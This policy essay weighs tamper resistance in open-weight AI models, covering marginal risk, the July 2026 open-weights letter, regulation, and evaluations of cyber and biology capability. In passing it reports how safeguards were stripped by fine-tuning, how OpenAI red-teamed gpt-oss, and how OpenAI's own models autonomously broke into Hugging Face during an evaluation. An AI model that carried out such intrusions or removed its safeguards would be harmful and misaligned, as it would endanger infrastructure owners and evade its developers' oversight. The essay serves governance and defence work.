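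Safeguards tied to one model tend to fail together when an attacker switches models, while a check outside the model works the same whichever model the attacker used. This is a good reason to invest in outer layers. Transformer calls for stronger safeguards, better-prepared societies and release standards that reinforce one another, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do. But outer layers don't make a model's own safeguards effective against someone willing to switch to another model.

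The outer layers have problems too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many such layers, from outbreak detection and vaccine stockpiles to offline backups, but finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-related threats. DNA screening has gaps where suppliers don't take part.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers a release unacceptable when the exposure it creates outpaces society's ability to absorb it. The same model can be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable two years later, once the outer layers of defence are in place. On this view, a hardened model mainly provides time to build those other layers.

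### What early adopters pass on

A developer who hardens a model first may also make it easier for others to follow, if it shares its methods. Little of this knowledge is public. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of popular 2025 language models from ten organisations and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. Six described some curation of training data for safety, and only one, gpt-oss, reported tests of tampering. Developers may use methods they don't report, but then others can't learn from them.

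The savings could be large because, as Casper and colleagues note, a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again. Documentation often omits how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering took. A developer who published those details could spare others a failed run.

In the earlier example with ten developers, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, each developer had to be about 84% sure that each of the others would adopt before doing so itself. If published methods cut the cost to 0.5, the figure falls to 72%. That is a real improvement, but a developer who believes protection requires universal adoption still needs a lot of confidence in nine competitors.

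Lower costs help only developers who already see some point in hardening. Casper and colleagues think that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards, and that the work is risky for researchers and offers them modest rewards. Thinking Machines, however, has shown some interest. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it says that it is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, and that it supports defenders and staged releases. If that research succeeds and the company publishes it, later adopters will benefit whether or not the company's own models are ever the most capable.

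### When hardening the leading model is enough

Let r be the level of capability that a particular attack requires, a the level of the most capable open-weight model, and u the level of the best unprotected one, all on the same scale. If u is already at or above r, hardening the leader does nothing about that attack. If a is below r, there is nothing to withhold. Hardening the leader alone works when

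u < r ≤ a

and no other open model has reached r. With the leader at 100, the best unprotected model at 80 and an attack that requires 90, it is enough to harden the leader. If the second model is at 95, its developer has to harden it too. The value of u also has to include whatever an attacker can add by fine-tuning the unprotected model, and in practice measuring such gaps is difficult.

The condition lasts until the unprotected models catch up. If they gain h points a month, and defenders raise the level an attack requires by g points a month, for example by patching software, the protection lasts for

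(r − u) ÷ (h − g) months

provided the leader's safeguards hold that long. With a gap of 10 points and h = 2.5, this gives four months if defenders do nothing, and nearly seven if g is 1. If g is 2.5 or more, the unprotected models never catch up, and hardening each new leader is enough indefinitely.

A few attacks may come close to that last case. Some people argue that defenders with the newest models can hold off attackers with older ones, and Toner accepts that this can partly work in some cases. It seems most likely to work in computer security, where a vendor can distribute a patch within days, although many operators of critical infrastructure are slow to install patches. But Toner counts both hacking infrastructure and helping a novice engineer smallpox as dangers that arrive at a fixed level of capability.

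For such an attack, g is close to zero. The first hardened leader provides its four months of protection, but after that every open-weight model that reaches r has to be hardened, including those far behind the leader. The minimum formula applies in full to all of these models.

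## The position that open releases should stay unrestricted

The minimum formula can also support an argument against restricting developers. If an attacker can already get a capability for $200, safeguards on the next model with the same capability protect nobody and burden the developer and its legitimate users. Most defenders of open releases instead start with what people gain from models they can download, and in July 2026 much of the American technology industry made that case to Washington.

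### The July 2026 letter

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debate was set off by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American systems. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the launch version of an open letter opposing such restrictions. It is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, all companies and organisations. The software developer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave the number as 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put it at more than 270 a day later. OpenAI signed after the launch. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not sign.

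The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of what they release and can hardly trace altered copies, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, while a closed model can fail in ways that nobody outside the company sees. If a few closed providers control advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure, competition weakens and customers get locked in.

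The signatories also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a widely used technique. They want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

The letter does not mention tamper resistance, and several of its arguments are compatible with it. A company could still download a hardened model, inspect it, adapt it to its own records and run it offline, but would lose the blocked capability. The arguments are stronger against a rule that small developers couldn't afford to follow. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, critics including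 David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Some of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips and cloud services to people who run open models.

Research on tamper resistance gives some support to the claim about transparency. Because Qi and colleagues could download the defended models and attack them, they were able to show that two published defences were fragile. But finding a flaw in an open model doesn't repair the copies people already have.

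### Marginal risk

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. For a single capability, the minimum formula gives a simple version of it. If C_old is the cheapest existing way to get the capability and C_new is the cost of getting it from the new model, the release saves an attacker

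max(0, C_old − C_new)

If the cheapest existing model costs $200 to crack and a new one costs $50, the new release saves an attacker $150. Tamper resistance in the new model could deprive attackers of no more than that $150, however much the developer spent on it. Export-control law uses a similar idea called foreign availability. The argument applies only to capabilities that attackers can already get from another model or tool.

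OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its August 2025 release illustrate the reasoning. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. Judging by this test, withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers very little. But the small gap between models doesn't show whether all of them are already dangerous, and the best scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

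Z.AI and Concordia AI accept the marginal-risk argument in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and would require only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. They add that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives, so the claim that others already offer the same capabilities is an assumption in those cases.

### Controlling chips instead of models

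*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the stronger claim that restricting models can increase risk. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative will turn to informal channels and unaudited foreign providers. Most countries can't train their own advanced models, so downloading a trained model is one of the few ways they can build national capacity. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs.

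The evidence that restriction drives people to hidden use is weaker. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey concerns office workers and company policies, so it provides little evidence about whether a would-be attacker would find a substitute for a missing model.

Gomes also points out that closed models share the weakness. In one experiment, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and less than $0.20. Gomes therefore wants openness with controls, and would put the controls in the hardware. One proposal, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-proof enclosure to AI chips and a processor that checks and enforces rules about their use. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

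- Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on verified installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report their compliance at intervals and lose some capability if they failed to.

Moving control from models to chips would make coordination easier. Dozens of organisations release models, but Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. A rule on chips would need the cooperation of only a few companies and their governments.

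The rules are poorly suited to tampering, though. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues needed only two graphics processors, far less computing than the large training runs that the record-keeping rule targets. Gomes makes the same criticism of European law, whose thresholds miss the small modifications that remove safeguards. The rule on verified installations is hard to reconcile with open weights, because people without a verified installation could no longer run the model.

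Gomes concedes that governments could misuse such controls for surveillance or to shut down inconvenient activity, and that older chips would operate for years without them. An attacker with older chips would be in much the same position as one with an unprotected model today. Smuggling would add to the supply. In December 2025 US authorities announced they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

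### Hugging Face and the models that refused

The best evidence for the letter's claim about defence comes from an attack on one of its signatories. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was one of the models that failed.

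The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials left the company.

This is one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Its staff advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack, but wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Defenders could also turn to OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer their most capable cyber models through restricted programmes, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. But a company under attack would need to have joined a programme beforehand and might still have to send its logs to the provider.

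The case's implications for tamper resistance depend on the safeguard. If every capable open model refused to handle attack code and nobody could remove that refusal, Hugging Face's staff might have had no model to use. A model trained without hazardous biology would have analysed the logs just as well. Defenders' need for open models is therefore a serious objection to hardening models against cyber misuse, where attack and defence draw on nearly the same knowledge, but a weak objection to filtering out the biology of dangerous viruses.

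### When each release raises the baseline

Marginal risk is measured from a baseline that every open release can shift. Bengio and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

Suppose regulators allow any open release that raises the risk of a successful attack by no more than 10% over the best model already available. Set the risk before the first release at 1, and let every developer use the full allowance.

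| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 6.73 | 10% | 573% |

All twenty releases pass the test, and the risk ends up nearly seven times as high. The figures are invented, but the compounding follows from the rule. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call judging open releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". They also object to treating closed models as permanent alternatives, because a provider can withdraw a closed model quickly.

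They prefer fixed baselines. Developers can compare what people achieve with a model to what they achieve without AI, for example with an internet search. Developers can also set an absolute limit. For open releases, Raman and colleagues suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert. Judging by OpenAI's troubleshooting test, the leading open models had passed that point by August 2025.

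A fixed limit also has a problem. A limit of 1.5 in the example would block the fifth release. But if only the fifth developer respected it, another would soon publish a similar model, and the fifth would have given up its product for very little benefit. A developer is right to look at marginal risk when it asks what its own decision will change. But when every developer uses that test, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

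Defenders of open releases can reply that risk also falls as people adapt. If better defences removed 5% of the risk after each release, the risk after the twentieth would be about 2.4 instead of 6.7. Defences would have to remove about 9% each time to hold the risk steady. The letter's signatories expect open models to speed up work on defences, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees that they would speed it up enough.

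### Whether wide access favours defenders

In a statement that Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. He wants to settle the matter by testing models before release, as part of a proposal that would cover both open and closed models.

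Amodei's company sells closed models, so he too has a commercial stake, though he denies that he is trying to protect it. His example is compatible with the Hugging Face case, in which investigators with a good model caught up with an attack on a computer network within hours. When a model helps design a vaccine, people still have to manufacture and deliver it.

The letter's signatories also argue that closed models can be breached and misused, and there are recent examples. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers this the most instructive event in the debate because the attack involved no open weights, and argues that it is a reason not to keep AI in closed systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions that people had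 used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

These cases show that keeping a model closed is not enough to make it safe, but they don't show that releasing the same model openly would add no risk. Anthropic discovered the misuse because Claude runs on systems it oversees, and it banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI could stop running the models that attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible and had to consider both hosted and open-weight models. Five days later, OpenAI could tell the public that the models were its own. If someone had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no way of knowing.

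## The position that rules should bind every capable model

One unprotected release can determine how much effort an attacker needs, so some people conclude that the law has to cover every capable model. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added protections. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability and came with few constraints. The index doesn't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check.

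Let F be the minimum circumvention cost that a law demands, and C_out the cost of getting capability K from the cheapest model the law doesn't reach. The law then guarantees that an attacker pays at least

cost(K) = min(F, C_out)

If F is $100,000, an attacker has to pay that much unless a developer the law doesn't cover has released a comparable model that can be cracked for $200. Supporters of a universal rule want to raise C_out to F by covering every developer.

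### Anthropic's proposal

In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment is whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

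He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. He also wants tighter controls on chips and on large-scale distillation, partly because these would slow the training of models that American law can't reach.

Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails mandatory testing. The developer of an open model would have to change the weights or withhold them, and there is no proven way to change them enough to pass a test for hacking. Above some level of capability, mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on open release, even though Amodei rejects a ban on all open models. He hopes that better methods will prevent this and mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the software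 company AE Studio.

### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models should never be released openly, but proposes keeping most models open and allowing limited access to some others. When a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without getting the weights. Government AI safety institutes would write the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long.

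The tiers would let researchers keep working with models that are too dangerous to release to everyone. But the download tier depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. If 200 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. The sandbox avoids this problem, though researchers who study tampering often need the weights themselves.

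### What a mandate would have to contain

Testing a model before release does not by itself make anyone harden it against tampering. A rule that required hardening would need a capability threshold, a test after simulated tampering, a minimum level of resources needed to circumvent the safeguards, and a duty that also applies to modified copies.

The threshold determines which developers have to comply. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all open models would burden the developers of many harmless ones. Regulators can measure size easily, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate. It would probably have to differ by subject, since a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology.

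The test after tampering matters because refusals can hide a capability. Suppose the limit is 50 points on a test of weapons-related biology. A refusal-trained model scores 10 because it declines most questions, but 70 after someone fine-tunes it. It would pass an ordinary test and fail one that included fine-tuning. OpenAI voluntarily ran a version of the fine-tuning test on gpt-oss. Regulators would also have to repeat the attacks and count the worst result, because Qi and colleagues' results varied so much between runs.

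The minimum circumvention cost is the hardest part of the rule to specify. If the price of computing halved every two years, an attack that cost $100,000 in computing today would cost $25,000 after four years. Regulators could set the floor in computing operations or training tokens instead, but neither measures how hard the data are to get. They would also have almost no published measurements on large models to guide their choice. A low floor would change little, and one that no known method can meet would effectively ban open-weight releases of the models it covers.

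Unless the rules also cover modified copies, a developer could meet every requirement and a stranger could publish an altered version the next day. The law could make either the publisher of the altered model or the site that hosts it responsible for compliance. Licence terms are a poor substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes.

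### How far current law goes

The EU AI Act already contains parts of such a mandate. It exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Act's Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, but does not set a minimum for what removing them should cost an attacker.

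European law does much less about modified copies. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, people who modify a model generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that cutoff is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 17-hour attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran on two graphics processors. Assuming a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second for each, it used about 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/25,000 of the cutoff. Tampering with a larger model takes more computing, but probably nowhere near 25,000 times more.

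The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September is also voluntary.

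Support for binding rules grew during the autumn. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. By December, Congress had three serious bills, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release.

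A separate bill, the American AI Security Act, addresses modification directly by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This would catch a company that changes its own model, but is much less likely to catch an anonymous person who removes the safeguards from someone else's model and uploads the result.

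All these bills will be hard to pass, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and may get some Republican help, but Congress moves slowly and Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

### Where to enforce a rule

| Point of enforcement | What the law could require | Who gets past it |
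|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing and hardening before release | Developers in countries without the rule |
| Hosting site | Rejecting untested models and deleting altered copies | People who use other sites or already have a copy |
| Cloud provider | Checking customers and refusing to run prohibited models | People with their own hardware, or who rent it abroad |
| Business user | Using only models that have passed | Attackers, who ignore the rule |

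Only the developer can build in safeguards before anyone else has the weights, so a mandate has to start there. Hosting sites could extend it to modified copies and foreign models. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, including many from Chinese developers, and a security company's scanner had already found vulnerabilities in thousands of the site's models. Automatic checks are therefore possible at that scale, but the scanner looks for technical flaws such as backdoors. Finding out whether someone has removed a model's safeguards requires running it and testing its responses. A site could instead require uploaders to provide proof that the model has passed a test. Many uploaders would move to sites without this requirement, but altered models would at least be harder for casual users to find.

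Cloud providers matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home. Governments already use these providers as a point of control. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A rule about which models customers run, rather than who rents the chips, would require providers to inspect customers' work, and many companies choose open models to keep their data private.

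Rules on business users are the least useful against attackers. Amodei wrote of the possible ban on American companies using Chinese models that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would therefore protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because someone planning an attack could still download the model.

The cost of banning Chinese open models would fall on ordinary companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open models compete on each of these. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token when companies buy access over the internet. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a company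 that runs a model on its own machines leaves no billing record with an outside service. Narrower limits are easier to justify. One bill would keep Chinese open models off government devices, where the worry is a flaw or backdoor in the model itself.

### Beyond the border

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes him asking what the alternative to open models would be. Hall also cites a Mozilla report finding that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

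Stoica's objection is strong if a national law is meant to protect people permanently. But until a developer elsewhere releases a comparable model, the law gives defenders the same time to prepare as partial adoption does. Protecting people for longer would require China to join an agreement or adopt similar domestic rules.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which commit the two sides to "exchange views on risks and benefits"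 but not to any common test.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The main result Bessent reported afterwards was an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but even that did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

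EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that could hold AI back. But Mint mentions a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders want regulations. Sharing test methods would be a modest step that needs no treaty, and a shared mandate would need common tests. So far, neither government has publicly committed to requiring tamper resistance of its own developers.

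### Incumbents, and models already released

The critics who accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business have a reasonable worry about any mandate, because a fixed cost takes up more of a small developer's budget. If testing and hardening a model costs $5 million, that is 0.5% of a $1 billion budget and 25% of a $20 million one. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers, but not a small company that trains a very capable model, the competitor large companies have most reason to fear.

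A rule that sets the same requirements for open and closed models can still favour closed ones. Passing a safety test after tampering is much harder for a developer who releases the weights than for one who keeps them on a server and can refuse to fine-tune on harmful data. Supporters can answer that the disadvantage to open models reflects a real difference in risk. That answer is fair if regulators test closed models through every route their customers have, including paid fine-tuning services like the one researchers used to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Public funding for tests would reduce the burden on small developers, but it would not make open models easier to harden against tampering.

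A mandate cannot recall weights that have already been released, so its start date matters a great deal. If a global rule took effect in two years and open models stayed one year behind closed ones until then, unprotected open models would have the abilities that closed models will have a year from now, and anyone could keep using them.

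## When two models are close enough to substitute for each other

Each of the four positions assumes something about which models an attacker would accept in place of a hardened one. If attackers would accept many unprotected models, hardening the leading model achieves little, and a universal rule has to cover many developers. A single developer can protect people without others' help if no unprotected model is an acceptable substitute, but only until a rival catches up.

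Two open-weight models can substitute for each other when both are capable enough for an attacker's specific purpose, whatever their general rankings. Suppose models A and B both score 70 on a broad index, but A scores 60 in biology and 50 in cyber work, while B scores 40 and 65. An attack that requires 55 in biology is possible only with A, so hardening A is enough to block it. An attack that requires 45 in cyber work is possible with either model, so hardening B won't block it unless A's developer also hardens A, even though B scores much higher in cyber work.

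The level of capability an attack requires also depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained virologist might want a model only to explain why one laboratory step failed, while a novice would need help with the whole procedure. Two models could therefore be interchangeable for the virologist but not for the novice.

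### Two different gaps

Most published comparisons measure how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the lag at six months to a year. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts it at four to eight months, based on outside data. These figures indicate how soon people may be able to download something like today's best closed model.

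Whether hardening an open model protects anyone depends on the gap between the best hardened open model and the best unprotected one, rather than the gap between open and closed models. Suppose the best closed model scores 100, the best open model is hardened and scores 90, and the best unprotected open model scores 70. If another developer then releases an unprotected open model that scores 89, open models still trail closed ones by 10 points, but the hardened model's lead over unprotected ones falls from 20 points to 1.

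Nobody can measure this second gap directly yet because so few capable models have been hardened. The closest alternative is to test several open models on the same tasks, which shows what an attacker would have fallen back on if the best model had been hardened.

### OpenAI's comparison before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical skilled attacker with a computing budget of several million dollars who could retrain a finished model but could not build an equally good one from scratch. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's training tools.

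The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, on data from experts and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They trained a separate version for hacking on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions these tests had to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI concluded that it would not.

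The closest rival differed from test to test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 matched the biology version of gpt-oss on hands-on knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 was slightly behind at finding errors in published protocols, and on long written questions about biological threats the differences among the open models were within the margin of error. But gpt-oss clearly beat all of its open rivals at troubleshooting procedures that scientists had written from their own laboratory work and that were not available online. An attacker who needed that kind of help would have gained from the release.

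The biology version scored one point higher than o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on hands-on knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The thesis on threat actors puts gpt-oss slightly behind o3 on hands-on knowledge, but a difference of about a point in either direction is too small to matter, since Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several points wide on some tests.

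OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rivals. Wallace and colleagues point out that this understates what an attacker could get from the rivals, which strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. When testing began, gpt-oss might have led open models in biology, but it had close rivals by the end.

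In the hacking tests, by contrast, training on the puzzles improved the model's scores by less than the margin of error, every version scored below o3, and no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. So in August 2025, the best open models might have been interchangeable for this kind of attack only because none of them could carry it out.

### How closely newer open models match

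By July 2026 that was out of date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed ones. In the first part, each model had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded person without security experience could solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest usually require ten years in the field.

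GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. During most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

In the second part, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model when it came out. AISI gives this result less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

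These figures give a rough estimate of the second gap. If Z.AI had hardened GLM-5.2 perfectly, V4-Pro would have been the best unprotected alternative. An attacker would have dropped from the level of Opus 4.6 to that of Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks, which is about three months of progress by closed developers. The drop would have been larger on the network attack. The loss would also have been brief, because Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. K3 later outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test of offensive cyber skills, according to The Decoder.

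Several other groups tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated the model's general and cyber abilities separately. The security company Irregular describes its tests in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports results from the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI.

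| Tester | Tasks | How GLM-5.2 compared | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 separate cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | Similar to GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Irregular | Multi-stage cyber scenarios | Solved none, and did worse than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | More than 6 months |
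| Graphistry and Semgrep, in Axios | Investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities | On par with leading US models | None |
| SaferAI, in The Next Web | Cyber and biology tasks | Behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | A few months |

GLM-5.2 was level with the leading models on some tasks and more than half a year behind on others. It could substitute for the best closed models of about four months earlier for someone who wants to find flaws in a program, but not for someone who wants an AI system to run an entire break-in.

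GLM-5.2 is another unprotected model. SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Hardening an open model that is no better than GLM-5.2 at a given task therefore protects nobody from an attacker who needs only that task.

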